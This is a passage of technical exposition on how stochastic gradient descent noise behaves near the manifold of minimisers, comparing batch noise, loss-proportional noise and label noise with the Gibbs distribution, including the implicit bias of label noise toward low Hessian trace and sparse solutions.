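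The noise also fades at interpolation. Example i contributes the gradient eᵢ∇fᵢ, where eᵢ is its error, so when all errors are zero, every batch gradient is exactly zero. Training therefore stops at any point of M it reaches, and the long-run distribution depends on the starting weights. The vectors ∇fᵢ are perpendicular to M, so even while some errors remain, batch noise does not directly push the weights along M. With a single example there is no batch noise at all. In the two-weight network with label 1, training with small steps from (2, 0.1) stops near (2.06, 0.49).

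Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II*, studied the fading of the noise without its unevenness, using a model in which the noise is equally strong in all directions and has variance γL, proportional to the loss. Setting the net flow to zero gives the stationary density L^(−1−2/γ), a power of the loss instead of an exponential. Near M the loss grows as the squared distance, so this density has a finite integral only if γ > 4/(c − 2), where c is the codimension. Below that threshold every stationary distribution lies entirely on M, and Wojtowytsch expects training to settle at a nearby minimiser that depends on where it starts.

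As γ falls to the threshold, the density collapses onto M. Wojtowytsch writes that the resulting distribution along M differs from the Gibbs limit, but a direct calculation does not support this. For two normal directions with curvatures κ₁ and κ₂, Wojtowytsch gives the density as the inverse of their arithmetic–geometric mean, whereas the Gibbs limit has 1/√(κ₁κ₂). Integrating a power of tᵀHt over a slice across M, with the substitution s = H^(1/2)t, instead gives det(H)^(−1/2) times a factor that is the same at every point of M. These are the Gibbs weights, so this model differs from the Gibbs distribution in when the noise stops but not in how it weights the minima at the threshold.

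### Label noise and the trace of the Hessian

SGD keeps moving along M if its noise does not vanish there. Adding fresh noise ±δ to the label at every step keeps the SGD noise from vanishing and gives it covariance δ²H on M, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. Li, Wang and Arora describe two phases of training with a small learning rate η. The weights follow gradient descent to M for about 1/η steps, then move along M over roughly the next 1/η² steps according to the limiting equation of the general theorem.

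The drift follows from the earlier averaging argument. Noise of covariance δ²H produces fluctuations with the same variance, ηδ²/2, in every normal direction. Averaging −½tᵀ(∂H/∂p)t over these fluctuations gives −(ηδ²/4) ∂(tr H)/∂p, so the trace of the Hessian replaces the log determinant. Label noise has no component along M, so there is no diffusion. The parameters therefore descend tr H deterministically until they reach a point of M where the trace is stationary.

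| Noise | Fluctuations across M | Motion along M | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | (βH)⁻¹ | Diffusion with drift from π and det H | Density π det(H)^(−1/2) |
| Batch noise, exact labels | Fade to zero | Stops | A point that depends on the start |
| Label noise | (ηδ²/2) × identity | Descent on tr H | Usually a local minimum of tr H on M |

On the hyperbola, tr H = u² + v² is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so label noise drives the weights to one of these points, whereas the Gibbs distribution stays spread along the curve. Label noise and the Gibbs distribution can also favor opposite solutions. If the normal curvatures are 1 and 1 at one point of M and 0.01 and 2.5 at another, label noise favors the first point, where the trace is 2 rather than 2.51. The Gibbs distribution favors the second, where the determinant is 0.025 rather than 1 and the density is therefore 6.3 times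 higher under a constant prior.

The difference can affect generalisation. Li, Wang and Arora consider a linear model with coefficients uⱼ² − vⱼ², where the true coefficient vector has only k non-zero entries out of D. The trace is a weighted sum of uⱼ² + vⱼ², so minimising it favours sparse coefficients. They prove that SGD with label noise recovers the true vector from about k log D examples, from almost any starting point. Gradient descent from large initial weights needs a number of examples proportional to D. For D = 10,000 and k = 10, k log D is about 92. Rotating the weights turns this model into a diagonal network. Langevin dynamics without regularisation does not favour sparse coefficients in that network, at least when the data determine the coefficients.

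For a general noise covariance, the drift need not be the gradient of any function. Li, Wang and Arora construct a loss whose minimisers form a circle, with noise only in the normal directions. The noise strength varies around the circle so that the drift always points the same way along it. In the limit of small learning rates, the weights go round the circle at constant speed and never settle.
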